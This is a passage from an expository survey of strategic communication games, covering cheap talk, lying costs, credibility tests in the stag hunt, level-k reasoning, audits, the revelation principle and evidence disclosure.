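|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
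| 3 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.075 to 0.325 | 0.575 to 0.825 |
| 5 | 0.225 to 0.475 | 0.1125 to 0.2375 | 0.6125 to 0.7375 |
| Limit | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The range of cutoffs halves each time the sender has a turn. The process eliminates babbling and converges to Crawford and Sobel's two-interval equilibrium.

The dominance is weak because a reply to "high" makes no difference if nobody says "high". Gordon and colleagues also use a version called *interim* dominance, which compares the receiver's replies after each message, even one that only a single value of t would send. In this version, someone sends each message. If everybody says "high", monotonicity means that only a sender with t = 0 could say "low", so the receiver would answer "low" with 0. A sender with t = 0 wants 0.1, so he prefers 0 to the 0.5 he gets by saying "high", and babbling breaks down.

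The general result needs a *regularity condition*, which Crawford and Sobel introduced. Roughly, if we build up the intervals from the bottom and make the first one longer, all the later borders must move up. The example with equally likely types and squared losses meets this condition. When the condition holds and there are enough messages, only the equilibrium with the most intervals survives. Without the condition, several outcomes can survive.

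Under iterated weak dominance, the order of elimination can affect the outcome. Gordon and colleagues prove that it doesn't here for a refined form of interim dominance. They conjecture the same for ordinary weak dominance and prove it in some cases, including the one in the table. They also show that players can reach the same outcome without reasoning through the rounds, if each keeps adjusting to the other's latest strategy from any monotonic starting point. They acknowledge that iterated weak dominance predicts behaviour badly in some well-known games, but the adjustment result makes its prediction here more believable for people who communicate often.

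### Why the surviving senders exaggerate

If we add the message "medium", there are more words than the sender can use, because b = 0.1 allows only two intervals. The elimination also determines which word he drops. Monotonicity ties an unused message to the values of t between those that send its neighbours, so we can check each candidate:

| Unused message | Who it would come from | Reply | Would anyone switch to it? |
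|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | t = 1 | 1 | Yes: a sender with t = 1 wants 1.1 and now gets 0.65 |
| "Medium" | t = 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes: a sender with t = 0.3 wants 0.4 and now gets 0.15 or 0.65 |
| "Low" | t = 0 | 0 | No: a sender with t = 0 wants 0.1, and 0.15 is closer than 0 |

"Low" is the only message that can go unused. Senders below 0.3 all say "medium", even those close to 0, and everyone else says "high". The receiver accounts for this and chooses 0.15 when she hears "medium". However many messages there are, senders with an upward bias use only the highest ones, because nobody wants the low action that the others would lead to. Senders with a downward bias understate instead, using only the lowest messages.

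### Claims that are credible by themselves

An older approach checks whether the receiver has reason to believe particular claims. In 1993, Joseph Farrell proposed a test of this kind for equilibria. An equilibrium fails if a sender could claim that its type belongs to some group, and exactly the types in that group would gain if the receiver believed the claim. The receiver can understand such a claim, called a *neologism*, because the players share a language that can express it.

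This test is too strict for Crawford and Sobel's model, where typically no equilibrium passes. At b = 0.1, for example, even the two-interval equilibrium fails. Senders with t above about 0.63 could announce that their t is in that range, and the receiver would then choose 0.82. They all prefer this to the 0.65 they get in equilibrium, while everyone below 0.63 prefers the receiver's equilibrium choice.

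Lo explains that this reasoning wrongly assumes that senders who don't make the announcement still get what they got before. If everyone above 0.63 stops saying "high", only senders between 0.3 and 0.63 still say it, and the receiver should now answer it with about 0.47. A sender with t = 0.6, who wants 0.7, would then make the announcement too, although it would be false for him. Economists call this objection the *Stiglitz critique*, after Joseph Stiglitz.

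Rabin's *Communication between rational agents* (1990) combines credible claims with *rationalizability*, which in a two-player game amounts to iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. Its solution, *credible message rationalizability*, assumes that the players have a rich common language, that senders with credible claims make them, and that the receiver believes them. It doesn't assume that the players have reached an equilibrium. Elimination then continues under these assumptions. In the treasure hunt, Sally gets her best result if Rob believes the truth, and she never gains by misleading him, so her advice is credible. Rob's plan of ignoring her is therefore eliminated at the start, which removes the obstacle that stopped strict dominance.

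Rabin's test doesn't help in the two-type game. Type D would gain if Column believed "I am type U", so that claim isn't credible, and he doesn't want her to believe that he is type D. Lo points out that every equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model passes the test, including babbling. Rabin's method gives the least a sender can credibly communicate. A related idea of Zapater's gives the most, but sometimes no proposal meets its conditions. Unlike both, Lo's approach restricts only how the receiver's replies to different messages compare, without requiring her to believe any particular claim.

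*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) responds to the Stiglitz critique by comparing whole equilibria. Suppose the players are in one equilibrium, and consider a message that some types send in another, the challenger. Those types switch to the message if they would gain from the challenger. The receiver then knows that they no longer send their old messages, so she answers those messages differently, which may make other types want to switch too. If every type that sends the message in the challenger ends up switching, the challenger is more *persuasive*. This is the same kind of unravelling as when sellers prove their quality one after another.

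Zeng applies the idea to three games of Farrell's, in which the sender has two types:

| Game | Sender's payoff if she learns his type | Sender's payoff if she learns nothing | Most persuasive equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| I Will Tell You | 3 for either type | 2 for either type | She learns his type |
| I Won't Tell You | 1 for either type | 2 for either type | She learns nothing |
| I Can't Tell You | 2 for the first type, 0 for the second | 0 for the first type, 2 for the second | She learns nothing |

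"I Can't Tell You" resembles the two-type game at p = 1/4. The first type wants her to know who he is, but the second would copy anything he said, so babbling is the only equilibrium. Babbling fails Farrell's test, so his test predicts no outcome, but it satisfies Zeng's criterion.

Persuasiveness requires no assumption about what words mean, which is an advantage over the methods of Lo and of Gordon and colleagues. But those methods can single out the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model, and persuasiveness doesn't. In some games it also ranks equilibria in a cycle, where each is more persuasive than the next and the last is more persuasive than the first. Zeng suggests that players might then settle on the least persuasive equilibrium, because its messages aren't open to competing interpretations.

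### When lying has a cost

Lying usually has some downside for the liar. Many people dislike doing it, and falsifying a set of accounts takes work. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik adds this to Crawford and Sobel's model by subtracting a penalty for lying from the sender's payoff. Each message claims a particular value of t, and the penalty rises ever more steeply as the claim moves away from the true value. A number k scales the penalty.

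In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost everyone exaggerates. If k is large enough, senders with low t also reveal exactly what t is. Each claims slightly more than any lower type would find worthwhile to claim, so the receiver can work out t from the claim. A sender wouldn't gain by being honest, because the receiver would discount his claim anyway and take him for a lower type. Nobody can claim more than 1, so the top types all claim 1, and the receiver can't tell them apart.

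Suppose that b is 0.1, k is 1, and a sender who claims m when the truth is t pays (m − t)². Kartik's equation for the senders who reveal themselves then becomes

m′(t) = b / (k(m(t) − t)), with m(0) = 0,

where m′(t) is the rate at which the claim rises with t. The exaggeration starts at zero and soon levels off close to b/k, which is 0.1. A sender with t = 0.5 claims about 0.6, and the receiver chooses 0.5. He loses 0.01 because she doesn't choose the 0.6 he wants, and another 0.01 on a lie that misleads nobody. From about 0.86 upwards, all senders claim 1 and she chooses 0.93. That is still far more information than she gets from cheap talk, where she learns only whether t is above 0.3.

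As k grows, the outcome approaches full honesty. As k shrinks towards zero, nearly all senders make the highest claim, and they can separate into intervals only by wording that claim differently. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts whose firms do business with the companies they rate. These analysts tend to inflate their recommendations, and the model predicts that they would do so less if their pay depended more on accuracy.

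Credulous listeners can have the same effect as a lying cost. Suppose the receiver takes claims at face value with probability q. If the sender exaggerates too much, a credulous receiver will choose an action higher than even the sender wants. Kartik shows that this is equivalent to a lying cost with k = q/(1 − q).

In the two-type game, a cost of lying can leave Column no better off. Suppose a false claim lowers Row's payoff by c, where c is less than 2, and type U tells the truth. At p = 1/2, type D still lies and gets 3 − c, and Column still plays L. At p = 1/4, type D lies two-thirds of the time. After hearing "I am type U", Column puts the probability of type U at 1/3 and is willing to randomize. She plays L with probability c/2, which leaves type D indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Type U gets 1 + c rather than 1, but Column still averages 0.75. If c is above 2, lying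 always earns type D less than the 1 he is sure to get by telling the truth, so strict dominance removes the lie, which it cannot do when talk is free.

### Exaggeration in a long relationship

When the same two people talk repeatedly, the receiver can threaten never to listen again if she catches the sender lying. If they care enough about the future, this threat can support her best outcome, where he always tells the truth and she always uses it for her own benefit. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, question whether she would carry out this threat. Ignoring him forever would hurt them both, so after a lie they would both want to agree on a fresh start, and he can foresee this.

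In one model, a sender and a receiver face a new, unrelated problem in each period and can see afterwards what the other did. No arrangement that is safe from renegotiation gives the receiver a payoff close to her best, because the sender gets a share of the gains in those that are. He may tell the truth while she chooses an action between the one she wants and the one he wants, or he may exaggerate while she knowingly acts as if she believed him. In the two-type game, such a compromise would have Column sometimes play L after Row admits to being type D, as a reward for his honesty.

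### Where the meaning comes from

One objection to the methods of Lo and of Gordon and colleagues is that they assume the meaning that a theory of communication ought to explain. In the standard model, a word means whatever the senders who use it have in common, and we use the theory to work out what that is. If we assume that "high" can't get a lower reply than "low", we seem to have settled part of the answer in advance.

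Under either approach, though, the assumption doesn't require anyone to tell the truth or believe what they are told, and it doesn't rule out any equilibrium outcome of the original game before the elimination starts. The players' incentives determine what "medium" ends up meaning. At b = 0.1 it means "below 0.3", and it would mean something different for another b. *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) likewise starts from a language in which a sender can truthfully say which action she wants. It finds that, unless the players have common interests, senders often use the language in ways systematically biased away from the truth.

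The prediction about how much information gets through also has support that doesn't depend on the assumption about language. Gordon and colleagues describe work by Dilmé, who assumes nothing about what messages mean and asks which equilibria survive every small change to the payoffs. Under the regularity condition, only the equilibrium with the most intervals survives. His method can't determine which words the senders will use, so the prediction that they exaggerate still depends on the assumption about language, or on something like a small loss of payoff from lying.

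Monotonicity also restricts what the receiver concludes from a message she didn't expect, which is harder to defend. Babbling is ruled out because she would take an unexpected "low" as coming from the lowest type. If she could equally dismiss it as a slip of the tongue, babbling can survive. The order on messages must also be common knowledge. Lo remarks that the standard theory makes the same prediction whether Rob's adviser speaks English or is an alien. If the adviser were an alien, Rob would have no grounds for ruling out the opposite plan, so no message would be weakly dominated.

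## Allowing lies about intended actions

So far Row has talked about what he wants. Now suppose both players know each other's preferences, and Row announces what he is going to do. The announcement is still cheap talk, and Row lies if he announces one action while planning another.

The standard example is the *stag hunt* that Robert Aumann used in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Each player can cooperate in hunting a stag or play safe by catching a hare alone:

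| | Column cooperates | Column plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Row plays safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both cooperating and both playing safe are equilibria. Both players prefer the first, but cooperating is risky. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability q, he expects 9q from cooperating and 7 + q from playing safe, so he should cooperate only if q is at least 7/8. Column faces the same choice.

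### Aumann's argument and two tests of credibility

Suppose Row says "I will cooperate". If he means it, he wants Column to cooperate too, because he then gets 9 instead of 0. But if he plans to play safe, he still wants her to cooperate, because he then gets 8 instead of 7. He would say the same thing in either case, so Aumann concluded that Column learns nothing from the statement.

Joseph Farrell had proposed a more lenient test in 1988, that a statement be *self-committing*. This means the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. Aumann's objection amounts to a second test, that the statement be *self-signalling*, which means only a speaker who meant it would want the listener to believe it.

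In a pure coordination game, a statement can meet both conditions. Suppose Row and Column get 2 each if they meet at the park, 1 each if they meet at the station, and nothing if they miss each other. Row tells Column, "I will go to the park." If she believes him, he wants to go there. If he were planning to go to the station, he would want her to go there too, so he wouldn't want her to believe him. The prisoner's dilemma is at the other extreme, because defecting is each player's dominant action, but each wants the other to cooperate.

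| Statement | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| "I will go to the park" (pure coordination) | Yes | Yes |
| "I will cooperate" (stag hunt) | Yes | No |
| "I will cooperate" (prisoner's dilemma) | No | No |

Schlag and Vida (2013), in *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria*, report that Farrell replied to Aumann that the timing matters. If Row has already chosen his action when he speaks, Aumann is right. If Row hasn't chosen yet and expects Column to believe him, he will choose to cooperate, since 9 is better than 8. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, also saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still "do a good deal" to bring the players to the stag hunt. Ellingsen and Östling quote this reply in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* and add that Farrell and Rabin admitted their theory was not entirely satisfactory.

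The outcome depends on whether Row might doubt that Column will believe him. If he is sure she will, he has no reason to play safe. If he thinks the chance that she will cooperate is below 7/8, he plays safe but still says "I will cooperate", in case it helps. To cooperate, Column would then have to be at least 7/8 sure that Row doesn't have this doubt.

*Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) describes a model of this worry by Baliga and Morris (2002), who added a second type of speaker, for whom the safe action is dominant. If we add such a type to the stag hunt, both types of Row want Column to cooperate, just as both types in the two-type game want her to play L, so she learns nothing from what Row says. If the chance that Row is the safe type is above 1/8, Column plays safe, and so does the ordinary type of Row. If the chance is below 1/8, there is one equilibrium in which Column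 and the ordinary type of Row both cooperate and another in which they both play safe.

### Elimination with a shared language

Strict elimination can't remove any message here, for the same reason it couldn't with talk about preferences. Lo therefore uses weak dominance again, with the language assumption from the treasure hunt, under which it is common knowledge that the listener won't do the opposite of what the speaker says. That leaves Column with three plans: always cooperate, always play safe, or believe Row.

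In a later version, Lo justifies this assumption. If Column thinks Row is telling her his plan, she uses their shared language to work out which plan each sentence describes. If she thinks he is telling her nothing, she responds to both sentences in the same way. Neither belief would lead her to take his words to mean the opposite. The assumption also allows for sarcasm, as long as both players recognize it.

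Lo works through an investment game with the same structure as the stag hunt. With Aumann's numbers, Row's payoffs are:

| Row says | Row does | Column always cooperates | Column always plays safe | Column believes him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I will cooperate" | Cooperates | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| "I will play safe" | Cooperates | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I will cooperate" | Plays safe | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| "I will play safe" | Plays safe | 8 | 7 | 7 |

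The elimination goes as follows:

1. Whichever action Row plans, saying "I will cooperate" is never worse for him than saying "I will play safe", and it is better if Column believes him. We eliminate both plans in which he says "I will play safe". None of Column's three plans is dominated yet.
2. Column now knows that Row will say "I will cooperate", but he might do either. If he cooperates, she gets 9 by cooperating and 8 by playing safe. If he plays safe, she gets 0 by cooperating and 7 by playing safe. Neither action dominates, so all her plans survive.
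3. Row still doesn't know whether she will cooperate, so both his actions survive too, and the elimination stops.

Only one message is left, but every combination of actions remains possible, including the one where Row cooperates and gets 0. Lo proves more generally that if every recommendation to the listener is self-committing, and the speaker's preferences over the listener's actions don't depend on his own action, talk rules out no pair of actions that could survive without it.

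The same method solves the meeting game because Row, like Sally in the treasure hunt, gains nothing by misleading the listener. Row says where he is going and Column believes him, so Row chooses the park, where they get 2 each. Lo's own example is Battle of the Sexes, where each player prefers a different meeting place. The speaker gets his favourite because he can name it and count on the listener to go there.

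Talk can also achieve partial coordination. In another of Lo's games, a couple would both rather go out than stay at home, but one wants them to go to the same place and the other wants them to go to different places. If one says "Go out, and go to the opera", the listener can follow the part they agree on, going out, and ignore the rest. After three rounds, neither stays at home, which guarantees each at least 2 instead of the 1 they would get if both stayed in, but they still can't agree on where to go.

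To handle messages with several parts, Lo (2021), in *Language and coordination games*, needs more elaborate conditions on how the listener may respond. Schlag and Vida (2015) complain in *Believing when Credible* that these conditions are intricate and hard to interpret. The stag hunt avoids this problem because Lo needs only that the listener either follows or ignores what she hears, and never takes it to mean the opposite.

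### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Ellingsen and Östling think that elimination credits inexperienced players with too much confidence in each other. They illustrate this with a game in which the column player has a dominant action, H:

| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 11, 11 | 0, 10 |
| **L** | 10, 10 | 10, 9 |

Two rounds of strict elimination lead to (H, H), with or without talk. But the row player risks losing 10 to gain 1 if he relies on the column player to be rational. He might well choose L, and hearing her say "I will play H" might reassure him. A theory in which he is certain she is rational can't explain why her message would matter.

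Their alternative is *level-k reasoning*, in which each player thinks only a few steps ahead. Level 0 chooses at random, and each higher level plays the best reply to the level below it. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, reports that most people appear to be at levels 1 to 3, while level 0 exists mainly in other players' beliefs. In two-player games without communication, a level-k player's choice survives k rounds of eliminating strictly dominated strategies. Level-k reasoning therefore resembles an elimination that stops early, except that the assumed level-0 behavior determines which of the remaining strategies a player picks.

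Without talk, a level-1 player plays safe in the stag hunt because the expected payoff against a random opponent is 7.5 for playing safe and 4.5 for cooperating. Players at every higher level then play safe too.

To add messages, Ellingsen and Östling assume that level 0 picks an action at random, announces it truthfully and sticks to it whatever the other player says. They also assume that anyone who expects the same payoff from a lie as from the truth tells the truth. If only one player speaks, this leads to the following behaviour:

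| Level | As speaker | As listener |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Announces a random action and does it | Acts at random |
| 1 | Expects the listener to act at random, so says "I will play safe" and does | Believes the speaker and does the same |
| 2 | Expects the listener to believe him, so says "I will cooperate" and does | Expects to hear "I will play safe", but cooperates if she hears "I will cooperate", which she thinks comes from an honest level 0 |
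| 3 and higher | Same as level 2 | Does what the speaker announces |

If nobody is at level 0, nobody lies and the players always coordinate. They both cooperate if the speaker is at level 2 or higher, and both play safe if he is at level 1. "I will cooperate" still fails Aumann's test, but a speaker who expects the listener to believe it wants to carry it out.

If both players send messages at the same time, a level-1 player believes the other's message and takes the action it announces. He can't predict which message he will receive, so he doesn't know what he will do and chooses his own message at random. A level-2 player knows that a level-1 opponent will follow his message, so he says "I will cooperate" and cooperates whatever he hears. Players at higher levels do the same. Two level-1 players may now miscoordinate, since each follows the other's random message, but one player at level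 2 or higher is enough to get both to cooperate.

Which arrangement is better depends on the share s of level-1 players. If everyone else is at level 2 or 3, the average payoffs are:

| | Average payoff | s = 1/2 | s = 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| One player speaks | 9 − 2s | 8 | 7.4 |
| Both speak | 9 − 3s² | 8.25 | 7.08 |

Two-way messages are better when s is below 2/3. Above that, the random messages of level-1 players do more harm than good.

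Ellingsen and Östling extend part of this to any two-player game in which one equilibrium is better for both players than every other outcome. Players at level 2 or higher always reach that equilibrium if one or both of them can speak. Without talk, players in one three-action game of this kind must be at level 5 or higher to reach it.

Better coordination doesn't always raise payoffs. In a version of Chicken, two bold players get 0 each and two cautious players get 2.5 each. When a bold player meets a cautious one, the bold player gets 3 and the cautious one gets 1. Without messages, players at levels 1 and 3 are cautious and those at level 2 are bold. If one player speaks, exactly one of the two is always bold, so the average payoff is 2. Players would average more than 2 without messages if fewer than a third of them were at level 2, because two cautious players would meet so often.

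These results depend on the preference for honesty, without which messages have no effect in the model. In *Language, meaning, and games*, Heller criticizes a related evolutionary model by Demichelis and Weibull, in which players are honest only when lying wouldn't benefit them. Heller shows that that model's efficient outcome comes from the discontinuity in these preferences rather than from small penalties for lying as such. The criticism seems less damaging here, because Ellingsen and Östling say their results would be largely the same if players got some definite benefit from being honest.

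### When the speaker gains by lying

Level-k players do lie in other games. Suppose that Column knows that Row is type D in the two-type game. Action D is dominant for him, but he gets 2 more if she plays L, which is her best reply to U. He might therefore announce U. The same assumptions about honesty give:

| Level | What Row announces (he always plays D) | What Column does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I will play D", because he expects her to act at random | Believes him |
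| 2 | "I will play U", because he expects her to believe him | Believes him, because she expects him to be honest |
| 3 | "I will play U", for the same reason | Plays R whatever he says, because she expects a lie |
| 4 and higher | "I will play D", because a lie would gain him nothing | Plays R whatever he says |

Row's lie works when he is at level 2 or 3 and Column is at level 1 or 2. A level 2 Column would have been better off without any talk. She would have expected Row to play D, so she would have played R and got 1. Instead she believes his lie and gets 0.

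Ellingsen and Östling give a similar example in which all players at level 1 or higher reach the only equilibrium when they can't talk. When the player with a dominant action can speak, he lies at levels 2 and 3. A listener at level 1 or 2 believes him, so the players miss the equilibrium. A listener at level 3 or higher ignores the message, so they reach it. For games with 3Q actions per player, where Q is greater than 1, Ellingsen and Östling construct cases where a speaker at level 2Q + 1 still lies and misses the only equilibrium. With six actions per player, that is level 5, which is higher than most people seem to reach.

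Crawford analysed lies about intentions in a 2003 paper on games of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In equilibrium, messages in such games convey no information and listeners ignore them. He showed that messages can affect behaviour if players reason in levels.

Matching pennies shows how this can happen. Row wants the two coins to differ, Column wants them to match, and Row announces which side he will play. If we again start from an honest level 0, Column believes Row at levels 1 and 2. Row therefore lies at levels 2 and 3, saying "heads" and playing tails. At levels 3 and 4, Column expects the lie and plays the opposite of what Row says, so Row tells the truth at levels 4 and 5. This pattern continues at higher levels, and whoever is exactly one level ahead wins.

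Lo's language assumption excludes the opposite plan that Column uses here. Under that assumption, telling the truth is weakly dominated for Row in matching pennies. Column realizes this and ignores him, which is also the equilibrium prediction. Lo defends the exclusion by arguing that if Row knew Column was reversing his words, he would change what he said, and she would lose her reason to reverse them. This argument holds if the players fully anticipate each other, but a level-3 Column facing a level-2 Row gains by reversing his words because Row doesn't anticipate the reversal.

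### Believing what could be true

Schlag and Vida assume that the listener believes the speaker whenever she consistently can. They apply this assumption to a whole set of possible messages, called a *language*. When Row speaks before acting, a language is *credible* if, in some equilibrium, after every message in the language, he would do what he said and Column would expect him to. She believes messages from a credible language and ignores all others.

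Suppose the language in the stag hunt has two messages, "I will cooperate" and "I will play safe". If Column believes Row's message, they both take the action it names, and neither wants to change. The language is therefore credible, and Row can choose between a payoff of 9 if they both cooperate and 7 if they both play safe. He says "I will cooperate", and they both do.

Now suppose Row acts in secret before he speaks. If he has already played safe, he gets 8 if Column thinks he cooperated but 7 if she knows the truth. He would therefore lie, so the language isn't credible and Column ignores him. Any equilibrium of the original game remains possible. The model gives Farrell's answer when Row speaks first and Aumann's when he acts first.

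A small change in payoffs makes talk useful in the second case too. If playing safe earns 7 whatever the other player does, Row gains nothing by lying after he has played safe. His message is therefore credible, so he cooperates and tells Column that he has.

When Row speaks before acting, however, the model rules out the doubt behind Aumann's objection, which is Row's fear that Column won't believe him. It assumes that after every credible message, the players are in an equilibrium and Column knows what Row will do. Row therefore can't say "I will cooperate" and then play safe out of that fear. Schlag and Vida say that this assumption makes most sense when the players know each other, and otherwise serves as a benchmark.

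The test can also be hard to pass, even when both players rank all the outcomes the same way. Schlag and Vida give an example with three actions per player. In every equilibrium, the speaker takes his first action with some probability, so he can't credibly say that he won't take it. Only a language with a single, empty message is credible, and the players may end up in an inefficient equilibrium. In Ellingsen and Östling's model, players at level 2 or higher would get the best outcome in this game. A level-2 speaker only needs the listener to believe the message he sends, while Schlag and Vida require every message he could have sent to be believable.

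### What each method predicts for the stag hunt

The table compares the predictions when only Row speaks, before either player acts unless it says otherwise:

| Method | Prediction | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict elimination | Any message and any actions | Players are rational and commonly believe each other to be |
| Aumann's argument | "I will cooperate" changes nothing | Column asks what Row would say if he planned to play safe |
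| Farrell's test | Both cooperate | Column believes any self-committing statement |
| Baliga and Morris | Both play safe if the chance of a safe type is above 1/8 | The players know this chance and are in equilibrium |
| Lo | Row says "I will cooperate", but any actions can follow | Common knowledge that Column won't reverse his words; weak dominance |
| Ellingsen and Östling | Both cooperate if Row is at level 2 or higher, and both play safe if he is at level 1 | Level 0 is honest, others are honest when lying gains them nothing, and each expects an opponent one level below |
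| Schlag and Vida | Both cooperate | Column believes Row when his language is credible, and an equilibrium follows each message |
| Schlag and Vida, if Row acts first | Any equilibrium of the original game | The same |

Lo's method is the safest choice when the analyst knows only that the players share a language, but it doesn't give a definite prediction of what they will do. To get one, the analyst needs evidence about whether speakers expect listeners to believe them. A record of what players said and did would help to tell the theories apart, because Lo's result allows Row to say "I will cooperate" and then play safe. In Ellingsen and Östling's model of one-way messages, no speaker in the stag hunt does this, and those who play safe announce it.

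## Changing the rules so that agents disclose truthfully

So far we have taken the rules for messages as given, but someone who runs a market or writes a protocol for software agents can change them. They can punish false statements, bind the listener to a response in advance, or have the agents agree on whether to share information before they receive any. They can also let each agent limit disclosure to others who have committed to using the information in a certain way.

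### Audits and fines

Suppose Row makes a cheap talk claim about his type. An auditor checks it with probability a and fines him F if it is false. Type D gains at most 2 by lying, so an expected fine, aF, above 2 deters him. A dislike of lying that lowered his payoff by more than 2 would also deter him, but the designer chooses the fine. With a fine of 10, auditing slightly more than a fifth of the claims is enough.

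A fine for lying doesn't penalize withholding. Only type U now says "I am type U", so Column can treat the claim as proof, but type D can still say nothing. At p = 1/2, silence gives him a payoff of 3 if Column infers nothing from it, or if type U stays silent too. The designer could also fine silence more than 2, but the auditor would then have to establish what Row knew, because an agent with nothing to report is silent too.

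Audits also cost money. Hearing the truth is worth an average of 0.5 per game to Column. At p = 1/2, Row claims to be type U in half of all games, and only those claims need checking. With a fine of 10, Column pays for about one audit in every ten games, which is worthwhile if an audit costs less than 5. But once type D has stopped lying, there are no lies to catch, and Column would save money by skipping the audits. If type D expects her to skip them, he starts lying again. She therefore has to commit to auditing, for instance by paying an independent auditor in advance.

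Auditors cannot check some claims. When firms tell each other their costs, the figures come from internal accounts that no outsider audits, and a contract that punished misreporting might violate antitrust law. Amir Ziv made both points in 1993, and *Communication in Cournot Oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2012) repeats them.

### Binding the listener in advance

Instead of fining Row, Column could announce how she will respond to each message and bind herself to it. Many such schemes are possible, but the *revelation principle* reduces the number that a designer has to consider. In any scheme where agents send whatever messages suit them, a mediator could instead ask each agent for his type and send the message that he would have sent. If he would have lied, the mediator lies for him, so he has no reason to lie to the mediator. Any outcome that a scheme can achieve can therefore also be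 achieved with truthful reports, and the designer only has to search among truthful schemes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) traces the first version of the principle to Gibbard in 1973 and credits Roger Myerson with the most general one. The Academy notes that researchers don't intend these truthful schemes to describe real institutions. They find the best one, then translate it into something more realistic.

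In the two-type game, a scheme based on cheap talk alone sets the probability x that Column plays L after "I am type U" and the probability y that she plays L after "I am type D". Both types of Row want her to play L, so both are honest only if x = y, which means Column ignores what Row says. No such scheme can therefore be truthful and also make Column's play depend on Row's report.

Commitment does help when there is a fine that is too small to deter lying by itself. If the expected fine is f, type D is honest as long as 2(x − y) is at most f. Suppose f is 1. Column's best schemes are then:

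| | Plays L after "I am type U" | Plays L after "I am type D" | Column's average payoff | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p = 1/4** | half the time | never | 1 | 0.75 |
| **p = 1/2** | always | half the time | 1.25 | 1 |

Without commitment, she gains nothing from the fine. If Row were honest, she would always respond to "I am type U" with L and to "I am type D" with R, so type D would lie. Commitment sometimes requires her to choose an action she knows is wrong. At p = 1/4, she plays R against half of the type U Rows, although she knows their type.

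The listener may not trust herself to keep a commitment. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) shows that in simple games where she has two actions, limiting what she sees works as well as commitment.

In the p = 1/4 scheme, an intermediary could pass on only half of the claims to be type U and report "no news" otherwise. Column would then want to play L when she hears a claim and R when she doesn't, so she wouldn't need to commit to doing so in advance.

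### When agents can prove some things but not others

The revelation principle can fail when an agent's type determines which statements he can make. Suppose job applicants have low, middle or high skill, and anyone can overstate their skill by one level without being caught, but not by two. An employer who wants to hire only middle and high applicants can do so by hiring only those who claim high skill, because middle applicants will exaggerate and low applicants can't claim high skill without being caught. No rule that elicits honest reports can achieve this, because she would have to hire applicants who claim middle skill, and low applicants would then claim it too.

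The mediator's trick fails here because accepting the truth in place of the lie removes a test that the lie had passed. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, show that the principle holds for all payoffs only if passing for others is transitive, meaning that if one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, then the first can pass for the third. In the example, low can pass for middle and middle for high, but low can't pass for high. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that this condition may be too restrictive in economic settings, and that designers should also consider schemes in which agents don't report truthfully.

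Evidence that an agent can show or hide meets the condition, since someone who can hide one document can hide two. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) asked whether a listener who sees such evidence gains by committing to a response. In their model, the speaker always wants a higher reward, and the listener wants the reward to fit what the speaker knows about himself.

Their example is a dean who sets a professor's salary. Half of the professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. If the dean can't commit to salaries in advance, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean pays everyone who shows no evidence 50, the average value of the two silent groups. To get professors to show bad evidence, she would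 have to promise at least as much for it as for no evidence. Since the professors with bad evidence are worth less, the best she can do is pay both groups the same amount, which is again 50.

If speakers lean towards the truth, the listener's best commitment gives the same outcome as the equilibria without commitment. Leaning towards the truth means that a speaker who would get the same reward either way reveals everything, and that there is always a tiny chance of the whole truth coming out. Without this assumption there may be worse equilibria. In a variant by Hart and colleagues, some professors with good evidence also have bad evidence. The dean might then suspect anyone who shows good evidence of hiding bad evidence and pay everyone 60, so that nobody shows anything. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) gives another reason to choose the truth-leaning equilibria. It proves that, outside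 special cases, they give the same payoffs as all the equilibria that pass its test of coalition-proofness.

The two-type game doesn't fit the model exactly because Column has only two actions, but the conclusion carries over. With provable messages at p = 1/2, Column can commit to answering silence with R. Type U then discloses and Column gets 1.5, but weak dominance already leads to this outcome, so the commitment only rules out universal silence. Suppose instead that Row lacks proof with probability q. Column then averages 2p(1 − q) + (1 − p) if she commits to R after silence, and 2p if she commits to L. L is better exactly when 2pq > 1 − p, which is also when she would choose it without commitment.

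Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to remain silent. In the United States, judges and juries may not hold a defendant's silence against him. Hart and colleagues argue that courts should be free to draw conclusions from silence, because a listener who makes the best commitment draws the same conclusions as an ordinary listener. In the two-type game, a Column who promised to ignore silence would lose 0.5 at p = 1/2 and nothing at p = 1/4. The argument assumes that the only aim is an accurate verdict, but a right to silence may also protect people from pressure to confess.

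A listener with several informants can also commit in advance to hearing only some of them. According to *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, competing parties who find reporting costly typically never reveal everything, and the listener may do better by refusing to hear one of them.

### Agreeing before anyone learns anything

Before Row learns his type, he might agree to share it. At p = 1/4, he averages 1 without sharing, because Column plays R. With sharing, he gets 3 as type U and 1 as type D, for an average of 1.5, and Column gains too. At p = 1/2, sharing would lower Row's average from 3 to 2, so he would refuse.

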